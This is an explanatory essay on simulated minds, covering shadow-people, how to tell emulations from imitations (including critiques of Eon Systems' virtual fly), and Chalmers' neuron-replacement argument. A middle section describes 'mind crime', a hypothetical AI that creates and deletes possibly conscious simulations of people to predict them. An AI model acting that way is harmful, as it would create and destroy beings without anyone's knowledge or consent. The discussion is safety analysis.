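People also leave traces, especially in one another's memories. Bostrom considers simulations in which only a few people, or just one, are fully simulated. The rest are "shadow-people", simulated in just enough detail that the full people don't notice anything suspicious. He isn't sure that shadow-people would take much less computing power than full people, or even that anything could behave exactly like a human without being conscious.

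In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) takes small simulated worlds more seriously. He notes that current simulations of a whole planet, such as climate models, represent people only as aggregates. If a simulation covered just one city, he thinks its builders might well be able to fake the news from elsewhere and repair any inconsistencies afterwards.

Chalmers replies that small simulations tend to grow. Suppose that only New York is simulated, and that he remembers a long video call from there with Schwitzgebel in California. The simulation had to produce Schwitzgebel's half of the conversation. Chalmers thinks that a crude model would be easy to detect, and that a good one would amount to nearly a full simulation of Schwitzgebel. This simulated Schwitzgebel would talk about his own friends, who would also turn up on calls, and the program would soon be simulating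 billions of people.

His reply works better for friends than for strangers. Schwitzgebel built an imitation of Daniel Dennett that some people could not tell from the real philosopher in short samples of text. Passing for a spouse over twenty years would be much harder. A builder who wanted to save money would probably give full minds to close friends and family and use extras for the crowds. Chalmers doubts, however, that the two groups could mix without trouble.

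Shortcuts make the number of worlds a poor guide to the number of minds. In the earlier example, *p* × *i* × *n* was 100 and almost everyone lived in a simulation. If each of those simulations had contained one real person and otherwise only shadow-people, the share of real people living in simulations would have been about one in a billion. Bostrom says there would have to be about 100 billion times as many one-person simulations as ancestor-simulations before most simulated people lived in one-person simulations. Schwitzgebel discusses a case with a million simulations of one person alone in a room and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. An inspector who opened programs at random would almost always find a solitary person, even though 99.9 per cent of the people would be on the planet.

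The inhabitants' memories can also mislead an inspector. Bostrom suggests that a program could skip part of someone's life and supply false memories of it. A villager might sincerely remember a winter of hunger, and be upset by the memory now, even though nobody experienced that winter.

### When a prediction may be a person

Besides mistaking extras for people, we could make the opposite mistake and run a person without knowing it, perhaps in a program with no streets or faces. Bostrom called one version of this "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). The usual example, given on LessWrong, is an advanced AI that simulates humans to predict their behavior. The simulations are so detailed that they are conscious, and the AI puts them through whatever situations it is testing, then discards them.

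In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an accurate enough model of a person might itself be a person. Astronomers could predict the planets' motion very accurately only once their models tracked the planets from moment to moment, which is how they deduced Neptune's existence from the irregular motion of Uranus. Yudkowsky expects the most accurate models of people to track them in the same way. If a good enough model of him were asked who it was, it would say that it was Eliezer Yudkowsky and that it seemed to have experiences, for much the same reasons he would. The model could be a person even if it was not him. An AI might test millions or trillions of such models and delete each one that turned out to be wrong.

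*Mindcrime*, an article on the AI safety reference site Arbital, lists other routes to the same result. An AI might model alien civilisations in detail, or possible future versions of itself. Even working out what the writer of a toaster manual meant could involve modelling a mind.

Better prediction may not require a more lifelike model. In Arbital's aeroplane analogy, a rough model may include only the shape, mass and engine power, but a model good enough for engineers has to simulate the air flowing over the wings. People may be different, because a program can often predict what they will do from patterns in their past behaviour. A supermarket, for example, can forecast your milk purchases without modelling your emotions. A program is more likely to need a lifelike model if it has to predict anything you might say or do in any situation, since it would have fewer patterns to rely on.

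A program could also calculate with probabilities for many possible people without representing any one of them exactly. According to Arbital's article, this might avoid the problem, but the calculation could still resemble a person closely enough to be conscious. Both views are guesses, because nobody has built such programs.

In *Nonperson predicate*, Yudkowsky (2015) proposes a safety test of that name, which classifies a program as either "Don't know" or "Definitely not a person". The test may return "Don't know" for any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that is a person. It wouldn't need a complete theory of consciousness, only some condition that every person meets and many useful programs clearly fail.

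A test that always returned "Don't know" would be safe but useless. Yudkowsky admitted that he had only trivial examples of anything better. Approving whole categories of program is risky, because a program that models gravity could in principle model an enormous system of moving bodies that worked as a computer, and that computer could run a person. This is unlikely to happen by chance, but an AI searching for the best way to predict humans might find some disguised version of a person once the obvious ones were forbidden. A reader of the Arbital article noticed that the test could also cause the harm it was meant to prevent, because if it ran a program to check whether the program was a person, it could run a person in the process.

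Another reader thought Yudkowsky was making the problem too hard, arguing that even an AI with only a rough understanding of Yudkowsky would know he would object to a literal simulation of himself, and that it could ask people about the doubtful cases. Yudkowsky answered that getting reliable answers to deep philosophical questions might involve trillions of models of him. The reader's proposal would probably prevent the most obvious offences, but it would do less to protect a model that nobody, including the AI, recognises as a person.

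### One program with many characters

The hardest case to judge is a world in which a single program supplies every character. For example, one language model might generate all the words and actions of forty people in a village. The baker worries about the harvest, and the priest remembers what the baker told him last spring. The program has no model of either character's brain, but it makes up their words as it runs instead of following a script.

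A simulated village of forty people could contain no minds, one mind or forty. It would contain none if the program only imitates people. It would contain one if the program is conscious and plays all the villagers as an actor plays parts. A villager's death would then kill nobody, just as Hamlet's death on stage doesn't kill the actor. The village would contain forty minds if the processing behind each villager is enough for a separate person. An operator who deletes the village baker might therefore be killing someone or only removing a character.

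A single human or em could do the same job, speaking for all forty villagers from behind the scenes. At the costs Hanson describes, using one em would be much cheaper than hiring forty. The village would then contain one mind behind all forty characters. The baker's pain should not be treated as the em's, because the em may be enjoying the performance.

Researchers cannot yet say with confidence which description fits a language model. In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Francis Rhys Ward proposes agency, an understanding of other minds, and self-awareness as necessary conditions for being a person. He found the evidence on whether current language models meet them surprisingly inconclusive. Chalmers thinks it is far from clear that anything could behave convincingly like a human without being conscious.

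One useful test is whether any part of the program belongs to a simulated baker alone. If the program keeps a file of facts about her and reads it only when she has to speak, the file may be no more than a novelist's notes. A process that keeps working through her worries when nobody is talking to her, and that draws on her memories but not another character's, would be better evidence of a separate mind, though it would not prove that she feels anything.

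### Checks and how they can mislead

An operator who has to decide what to do with an unfamiliar world could try several checks:

- Talk to the figures at length and come back another day. This exposes simple scripts, but a good imitation may pass, and an em with a poor body model or a bad temper may fail.
- Measure the computing load. It limits how many minds could be running at human speed, but a slow em uses very little, and detailed scenery can use a lot.
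- Look at what is in memory. A running em needs about as much whatever its speed, but so does a backup of an em that is not running.
- Look for separate brain models in the code. Finding one is strong evidence that someone built the world to hold a person. Finding none is weaker evidence, because the brain may have no file of its own or the program may contain a person whom nobody intended to create.
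- See what happens to a figure when no one is watching. Extras may stop or vanish while a mind goes on thinking, but a paused em stops too, and a script can keep a lamplighter walking his round all night.
- Find out what the program is for. A game probably needs extras and a traffic model probably needs only averages, but a program that predicts particular people in great detail needs a closer look, even if its only output is a number.

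## Checking that a brain model is an emulation

An operator who finds a brain model in a running program still has to check whether it works the way the original brain did. Watching how it behaves is a poor test. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Michael Andregg (2026), called the fly a real uploaded animal. About two weeks later, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) presented a virtual fly that walked very realistically with a worm's wiring in place of a brain.

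### Matching the output and matching the workings

Sandberg and Bostrom give a mathematical version of the difference between an emulation and an imitation. Take a system, such as a brain, whose state at time *t* is *x*(*t*). It receives inputs *I* and produces outputs *O*. One rule, *f*, turns each state into the next, and another, *g*, turns the state into an output:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*))

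A model of the system has its own state, *X*, and its own two rules:

*X*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*I*, *X*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *G*(*X*(*t*))

The model is an imitation if, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs, it gives the same outputs as the original, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if *F* is also the same rule as *f*. The model may label its states differently, as long as each state corresponds to exactly one state of the original.

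Suppose a lamp lights on every third press of a button. A wheel inside it has three positions and moves one step per press, and the lamp lights whenever the wheel returns to its starting position. A program that cycles through the letters A, B and C, and lights a lamp at A, is an emulation because only the labels have changed. Another program counts every press and lights the lamp when the total is divisible by three. Its output is right, but its state keeps growing while the wheel repeats the same three positions, and the output rule *G* hides the difference. Nobody would notice until the counter ran out of digits. With a three-digit counter, the thousandth press changes 999 to 000, and the lamp lights twice in a row.

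The language model trained on somebody's diary is an imitation of this sort, because it has learned only the statistical patterns of the text. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that the diary holds far too little information to work out the state of its author's brain. People with many different brain states could have written the same pages. A longer diary would let the model match the author in more situations, but *F* would still be a rule for predicting words.

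But the strict definition is too demanding for a brain model. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two runs have little in common, and Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically. Because real brains work despite being full of noise, Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors only have to be smaller than the brain's own noise. The model would then behave in a way the original brain might have.

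A faithful em might therefore order soup on a day when the original would have ordered salad, and two ems from the same scan would soon begin to behave differently. A tester has to check whether the em's behavior stays within the original's usual range, not whether it matches a record of what the original did next. This requires many observations of the original.

### Levels of success

A brain model can succeed at some things and fail at others, so Sandberg and Bostrom set out a series of targets:

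| Level | Name | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of the objects in the brain at a chosen scale, with their properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A three-dimensional scan of a whole brain at high resolution |
| 2 | Brain database | The scan and the parts list combined, so that each object in the scan has a counterpart in the model |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with a substantial range of the species' basic brain activity, such as sleeping and waking states |
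| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour typical of the species, including its capacity to learn |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity closer to that of the original brain than to any other, with most of its memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job, and be accepted in it |
| 6b | Mind emulation | Experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have produced |
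| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being a continuation of the original person |

There is no running model below level 3, and Sandberg and Bostrom don't count a scan or a database as an emulation, even if it is useful to neuroscientists. An em in Hanson's sense has to reach level 5. Sandberg and Bostrom say that people who knew a pet would be able to recognise it in an emulation at this level. Whether a level 5 emulation would also be conscious (6b) or be the same person (6c) depends on philosophical arguments that a tester can't settle.

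Of the three criteria at level 6, 6a looks like the practical one. In its most demanding version, people who knew the original person well would ask questions and be unable to tell whether the original or the emulation had answered. But an imitation might also pass, since language models already do plenty of office work. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that it isn't obvious how the three criteria relate to one another, or whether success at levels 4 and 5 would lead to meeting them.

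### How much detail is enough

The formal definition doesn't specify what engineers should include in the state *x*. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) mentions ion concentrations, receptor densities, and patterns of phosphorylation (chemical tags on proteins). A model that tracked every molecule would be impractically large. Whole-brain emulation therefore depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, the assumption that at some level of detail, what happens on smaller or faster scales no longer affects how the larger system works.

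Computers have scale separation by design, which is why an emulator can ignore the electronics. Lasers have it too, so physicists can accurately predict how a laser's light grows and fades without following the individual atoms. Turbulent water doesn't have it, and predicting a large eddy requires simulating the small ones.

Nobody knows which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment by Houweling and Brecht in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. This isn't a problem for a model that includes every neuron. It would be a much bigger problem if single molecules regularly had such effects and those effects were part of how the brain works, not just noise.

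The gap might come at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry, or lower down, between individual molecules and their average concentrations. The experts at the 2007 workshop behind the study ranked the possibilities on an eleven-step scale from abstract modules down to quantum physics. Most chose steps 4 to 6. Step 4 is a network of neurons that fire, step 5 adds the voltages and currents within each cell, and step 6 adds the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Two participants thought a coarser model might be enough, while two others thought early emulations might have to model the states of protein complexes. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if there is no gap.

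This also affects whether a scan can capture someone's memories, because a scan is a still picture of a brain that has stopped working. In *What are memories made of?* (2025), Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70 per cent agreed that the pattern of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses are the main things that maintain long-term memories, but the respondents did not agree on which specific features matter. Their median estimate of the chance that anyone could extract memories from a static snapshot was around 40 per cent, and their median for building a working emulation from a preserved brain was about the same. These are opinions, and an experiment on a small animal would be stronger evidence.

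Zanichelli and colleagues propose a lower bar called a "minimal brain emulation", which separates emulations from imitations without promising accuracy. The web edition of their report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists what such a model must have:

- approximately all the neurons in the brain
- an accurate connectome, down to the level of synapses
- different types of cell
- model neurons that are at least "point neurons", which fire like real ones but have no shape
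- timing fine enough to capture individual firings.

The list leaves out learning and neuromodulation, the slower chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits respond. A model could therefore qualify as a minimal emulation without being able to remember anything that happened to it, which would put it well short of level 4. Zanichelli and colleagues acknowledge that passing the minimum only makes a model a candidate for faithful emulation. Schons, who led the work on the report, asks for much more in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, including connections that grow and disappear, interacting systems of chemical signals, cells other than neurons, and a virtual body. Schons concludes that no existing brain model is fully accurate biologically.

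### From the worm to the human brain

The figures below come from Zanichelli and colleagues and from Schons. The last column matters because a wiring map doesn't show how neurons behave, so researchers need recordings from living brains to check a model.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Share of neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 | About ten complete connectomes | About 50% |
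| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged several times; tracing and checking under way | About 80% |
| Adult fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and for a male brain and nerve cord | About 1% |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain | 1–2% |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, about 0.00007% of the brain | Close to 0% |

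The worm C. elegans should be comparatively easy to emulate, because it has only about 300 neurons and biologists published its wiring in 1986. The OpenWorm project built a simulation of its nervous system and body in the 2010s, and a newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, lets the simulated worm sense its own movement and respond. Schons nevertheless describes the range of simulated behaviour as limited and often inaccurate. One reason may be that a worm's neurons also communicate chemically outside their synapses. Studies of living worms have found that wiring alone is a poor guide to how activity spreads between neurons, so a connectome may not be enough for an emulation.

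A model of the zebrafish larva called simZFish links a simple network of neurons to simulated vision and a body, and has controlled a swimming robot. It covers only the fish's responses to what it sees. Mouse and rat models cover parts of the brain. One simulates about 52,000 neurons in the mouse's visual cortex, with connections that the modellers had to infer from a mixture of data.

In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran a model with all 86 billion neurons of a human brain, which was an impressive test of hardware. Asimov Press reports that it needed 14,000 graphics processors and ran at 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain, but the scan was far too coarse to show individual cells. They also gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. Without an accurate connectome, the model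 fails the minimal test, and nobody could expect it to share that author's memories.

### Cost, storage and dates

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, while recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron. In October 2025, Schons put the cost at more than $1,000 per neuron for mice, whose neurons are larger and more tangled.

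In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain to map its connectome would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years, according to Asimov Press. Paying people to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron would cost another $7–21 billion, and the whole project could last 17 years. In January 2026, Asimov Press described a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. Three advances account for the lower cost and shorter time: a gel that swells brain tissue to twenty times its size, so that cheaper light microscopes can see the connections; protein labels that give each neuron its own colour; and Google's PATHFINDER software, which does much of the checking.

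For 70 million neurons, Wellcome's total comes to roughly $100–300 per neuron and the newer estimate to about $1.40. The newer figure is about 700 times lower than the cost Schons reported three months earlier, so it should be read as a forecast of what new methods could achieve together, not as a price any laboratory has paid. Even at $1.40 per neuron, a human brain would cost about $120 billion.

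The images also take up a lot of space. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill about one exabyte (a million terabytes), and those of a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes. Their web edition gives half of each figure. Compression could help a lot, since recent methods have shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128.

Running the finished model might need more computing power than Bostrom's figures suggest. According to the web edition, a human-scale simulation needs one to three million gigabytes of memory and about 10^19 operations per second, which is 100 to 1,000 times his main estimates. By that speed estimate, the computer that could run at most a hundred minds in the earlier example couldn't run even one at human speed. These numbers are uncertain, however, since the two versions of the report differ by a factor of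 at least fifty for the mouse.

Forecasts vary just as widely. Muir (2026) writes in *How far are we from human brain simulation* that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years, and that human brain emulation might happen in our lifetime. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists' median estimates were around 2045 for an emulated worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. Some of the gap may come from different ideas of what counts as emulating a brain, because re-creating "brain function" could mean something much closer to a minimal emulation than to a copy of one animal with its memories.

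### A fruit fly's brain in software

The fruit fly is the largest animal for which researchers have both a complete connectome and a working model of the brain. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons using the connectome and a prediction of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, called leaky integrate-and-fire. It has a voltage *v*, which rests at −52 millivolts, and incoming signals build up a quantity *g* that pushes the voltage up or down:

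d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *v*<sub>rest</sub>)) / *T*

Here *T* is 20 milliseconds. The voltage leaks back towards rest unless more signals arrive, and *g* fades over a few milliseconds. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. After 1.8 milliseconds, its signal changes *g* in each neuron it connects to, by an amount that depends on the number of synapses between them. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, all the values of *v* and *g* make up the state *X*, and these rules are *F*. Shiu and colleagues left only one number to adjust, the strength of a single synapse, and took the rest from the connectome, the neurotransmitter predictions and earlier work on flies.

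The researchers first tested the model on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. Activating the sugar-sensing neurons in the model made MN9 fire every time. When the researchers randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 simulations, which is good evidence that the wiring was producing the response.

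The model also made a new prediction about a group of taste neurons labelled Ir94e. Biologists had thought these neurons attracted flies to low levels of salt, but in the model they inhibited MN9. When Shiu and colleagues used light to activate them in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar water. They still responded to a strong sugar solution, as the model had also predicted. An imitation built by copying known behaviour would have had no basis for these predictions.

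Of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments, which is a strong result for such a simple model. But 106 of those predictions came from a single screen, in which the researchers activated one type of cell at a time and watched whether the proboscis moved. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent. However, only 14 types had any effect, so predicting no movement every time would have been 87 per cent accurate. Without the screen, the model's accuracy was 84 per cent, which is probably the fairer figure.

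Neurons in the model are silent unless stimulated, so neurons that quieten others often have nothing to quieten. The model wrongly predicted that activating one such cell type, Phantom, would not move the proboscis. It also missed the role of another type, Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues list other omissions, such as the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, and internal states like hunger.

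By the minimal standard, the model does fairly well on wiring and timing but is weaker on cell types, because its neurons differ mainly in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit. Its neuron count is borderline. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* gives the full count as 139,255, so the model would pass the 90 per cent threshold in Zanichelli and colleagues' report but miss the 95 per cent threshold in the web edition. The model falls short of level 3 on Sandberg and Bostrom's scale because it goes completely silent when nobody stimulates it, and so has neither a sleeping nor a waking state.

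### What Eon's fly did

Eon Systems gave this brain model a body by connecting it to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly with 87 joints that other researchers had built from X-ray scans (*How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly*, 2026). The two programs take turns every 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches something sweet, the software activates sugar-sensing neurons in the brain model. It then reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and passes the result to the body. Shiu now works at Eon Systems and holds shares in it, as Zanichelli and colleagues disclose in the web edition of the report that Shiu co-wrote.

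Those commands are very simple. One type of neuron sets the forward speed, two others steer, another triggers grooming, and MN9 triggers feeding. Real flies have more than 1,000 of these descending neurons. The virtual body's controllers can already produce a walk, because their makers trained them to imitate real flies. In a living fly, around 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn commands into coordinated steps, and Eon's model has none of them. Eon compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but with this method the brain model never had to produce the steps itself.

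Andregg's announcement credited the fly with "91% behavior accuracy". That number matches the accuracy of the 164 predictions in the 2024 study, which were about neurons and simple reactions and came from a brain model with no body. It doesn't measure how closely the fly in the video behaves like a real one, and Eon's technical account gives no such measurement. In *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, reposted by the forum user General_Effort, an Eon co-founder said the earlier model predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure probably comes from the screen of 106 cell types, which had 101 correct answers.

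Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "upload". Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another Eon adviser, reposted the comment. Shiu largely conceded the point, telling The Transmitter in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

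A more serious objection, from Preserving Hope, is that the whole connectome could be replaced by a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The Carboncopies Foundation adds that a body with built-in balance and walking can turn even random signals into something that looks like behaviour. The flickering brain activity in the video comes from a separate model of the fly's visual system, and Eon admits that it is "somewhat decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does.

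These objections mean the video isn't evidence of an upload, but they don't show that the brain model had no effect on the fly's behavior. The shuffling test of 2024 suggests that if the connections had been scrambled, sugar would hardly ever have made the fly feed. The wiring therefore seems to trigger at least one action for roughly the right reason, which is an achievement, though feeding is only a small part of what a fly does.

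Eon says that the model largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, and Andregg concedes that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories. A real fly responds differently to sugar when it has just eaten, and it can learn to avoid a smell. There is also no evidence that the model resembles the particular female whose brain supplied the wiring, so it is far from reaching level 5.

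Brunton and colleagues gave a virtual fly the 302-neuron nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* to show that a realistic walk proves little about a brain model. They connected 148 sensors on the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random, left the worm's wiring unchanged, and trained a separate artificial network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's legs. The fly walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination, although worms have no legs and a fly's legs alone use more motor neurons than a worm has neurons. Brunton and colleagues call the model scientifically meaningless. They think a random network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's, because all the learning took place in the artificial network.

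*The digital sphinx* did not test that last claim, as one reviewer pointed out in eLife's public reviews. Another noted that worms wriggle rhythmically, so the trained network may have been using a real rhythm in the worm's wiring. The experiment also differs from Eon's. The Transmitter reported that Eon had used the same kind of training to join its brain and body, but according to Eon's own account, the team chose the links by hand. In both cases, however, the skill of walking came from outside the connectome, so the walk does not test the brain model.

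### Tests that would expose an imitation

The most obvious check on a claimed emulation is to scramble its wiring, which takes little effort. If the behaviour survives, the wiring wasn't producing it. Shiu and colleagues' model passed this test for feeding, but the food-finding fly that Muñoz Arias rebuilt failed it, doing just as well with a scrambled network once the network's single contribution was fixed. Reviewers of *The digital sphinx* asked for the same control, along with a random network and other simple systems in place of the worm.

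A tester can also interfere with single neurons and see whether the model and the animal change in the same way. Shiu and colleagues picked six types of neuron that, according to the model, a fly needs to extend its proboscis to water. Silencing five of the six in living flies had the expected effect. The script about dust and sugar has no neurons to silence, so it would fail such a test.

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that testers should compare the model's internal activity with the animal's, including when the animal isn't doing a task. Flies, for instance, have an internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. If the digital fly turns left and the activity in its compass doesn't change, something is wrong with the model, even if the turn looks realistic.

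But matching recorded activity isn't enough either, because a program can learn to imitate a brain's internal activity as well as its behaviour. In ZAPBench, a zebrafish benchmark, programs predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons from their past activity. Some of the first entries treated the recording as a video and predicted the next frames. Such a program might do very well without modelling how the neurons are connected. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want tests that also cover behaviour in a body and responses to deliberate interference, where a program that has only learned the usual patterns is more likely to fail.

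Unfamiliar situations are useful for the same reason. Eon's fly had only one sensible option at a time, so almost any rule that responded to dust and sugar would have produced the right behavior. A harder test would present food and danger together, or damage one of the fly's legs, and compare its behavior with that of living flies. The builders would have to declare in advance which controllers they had added to the body, or the tester might be grading those instead of the brain model.

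None of these tests shows that a model is a copy of one individual. To test that, researchers could train a fly to avoid a particular smell, leave a similar fly untrained, and build a model from a scan of each brain. If only the trained fly's model avoids the smell, the scan has captured a memory. If both models avoid it, or neither does, they are at best models of a generic fly. Someone other than the modellers should keep the record of which fly was trained, because the modellers could easily adjust a model until it gave the right answer.

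The equivalent for a person is a question the diary model can't answer, about something never recorded in a diary, a photograph or a message. People misremember and confidently invent details to fill gaps, so the em shouldn't have to be perfect. It should make about as many mistakes as the original did, and preferably some of the same ones.

Comparing inner activity will be much harder with human brains than with fly brains. Scanning destroys the brain, so researchers have to make any recordings first, and current methods record almost none of a human brain's neurons individually. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain true of large brains for the foreseeable future. They recommend working out how structure determines activity in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then applying those rules to larger brains. The first human emulation would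 rest partly on rules that nobody had fully tested in humans. A volunteer could help the testers by writing down a few hundred private memories before the scan and leaving them, sealed, with someone who has no stake in the result.

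## The argument that a faithful em would be conscious

Suppose an em passes every fidelity test anyone can think of. It remembers things the original told nobody, and its inner activity stays within the original brain's usual range. Testers would then have good reason to think the model works as the brain did, but they still would not know whether it feels anything, because no instrument detects experience. The best-known argument that it would feel something comes from Chalmers, who asks what would happen to a person's experience if surgeons replaced their neurons, one at a time, with artificial parts that did the same job.

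### What Chalmers sets out to prove

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defends "organizational invariance", the principle that if a system is conscious, any other system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough level of detail, has experiences of exactly the same kind. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels.) A description of a system's functional organisation lists its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside input, but not what the parts are made of. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation in similar terms.

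The level of detail has to be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave, and Chalmers thinks neurons are probably detailed enough for a brain. An imitation does not qualify, because it produces the same behaviour by different rules. So even if the argument succeeds, it gives no reason to think that a language model trained on somebody's diary is conscious.

Chalmers accepts that an unconscious duplicate of a person is conceivable, but claims that the laws of nature rule it out. In *Mind Uploading* (2014), he admits that we have no idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but adds that we have no idea how a system of neurons could be either. Earlier appeals to intuition had ended in a stalemate. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined organising the population of China to pass signals as neurons do, and thought it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers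 replied that a hundred billion cells do produce a mind, though that seems just as strange.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers starts by assuming the opposite of what he believes. Suppose that silicon cannot support experience, so that a silicon duplicate of him, called Robot, has his functional organisation and feels nothing. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Surgeons replace one of his neurons with a chip. Tiny converters turn the incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip works out how the neuron would have responded, and more converters turn the result back into electrical and chemical signals. The neighbouring neurons receive exactly what they would have received anyway.
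2. The surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron too. The two chips can now exchange digital signals directly, without converters between them.
3. They continue until no neurons are left. If other brain cells affect the processing, they replace those as well. The result is a copy of Robot.
4. At every stage, the patient behaves as he would have done without the surgery, and says the same things about what he sees and feels.
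5. He was conscious at the beginning and, on the starting assumption, is not conscious at the end. His experience must therefore have vanished suddenly or faded. If neither is believable, the assumption is wrong, his experience stays throughout, and Robot is conscious.

If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron with a chip could end a patient's full-colour experience of a basketball game, and swapping the neuron back could restore it. Chalmers says that no known law of nature has a jump like this, and that any particular point for it, such as 25 or 50 per cent replacement, would be arbitrary. If someone insists on a critical neuron, the surgeons can replace it in ten smaller steps. Either the experience now fades over those steps, or it vanishes at one of them, which the surgeons can divide again. If it kept vanishing suddenly, the patient's consciousness would eventually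 have to depend on a few molecules.

Chalmers argues against fading by describing Joe, who is about halfway between Chalmers himself and Robot. At the basketball game, Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms but experiences a tepid pink and a murky brown. He complains about the noise and his throbbing headache but experiences only a distant rumble and a mild twinge. Joe reasons soundly, yet he is mistaken about almost everything he is experiencing and has no way of finding out. Chalmers finds this very hard to believe, because conscious people who are thinking clearly can generally tell what their experience is like.

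Experience fades in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep, but their abilities fade too, and a drowsy person doesn't usually claim to be wide awake. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind. Chalmers answers that something has gone wrong with how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe's beliefs form just as they did before.

One objection is that Joe might know what was happening but be unable to say so. The philosopher John Searle imagined a patient who goes blind during the replacement and hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that the patient's horror would have to show up somewhere in the processing. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when they supported the thought that this was a nice basketball game, and nobody supposes that the chips are having new thoughts of their own.

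### Whether an em's pain would feel like ours

Even if an em is conscious, its experiences might differ from the original's. It might see blue where the original saw red, or feel something unlike pain when it says that its foot hurts. Chalmers has a second argument against this possibility. If a silicon duplicate sees blue where he sees red, then the series must contain two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in his head as a backup, with a switch. Each time they flipped the switch, the apple on his desk would change colour for him, but he would not notice, because the rest of his brain would receive the same signals as before.

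Chalmers originally thought the switching argument was the stronger of his two, but he now prefers the fading argument. The switching argument also doesn't directly cover fast ems, because an ordinary brain couldn't be expected to work normally with a circuit that runs a thousand times too fast. Surgeons could test a slowed-down version, but that would leave open whether speed itself changes what an experience is like. Chalmers thinks it would be arbitrary if speed could do this when nothing else could. He is probably right, but nobody has any evidence about what life would be like for a kilo-em.

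### From silicon parts to software

An em would be a program, without a separate chip for each neuron, and one processor might update thousands of model neurons in turn. Chalmers therefore needs a further step from silicon hardware to software. In the 2014 version of his argument, a tiny device attaches itself to each neuron, learns to simulate it, takes its place, and sends the processing to a computer by radio. Once every neuron has been replaced, all the processing may be happening in the computer.

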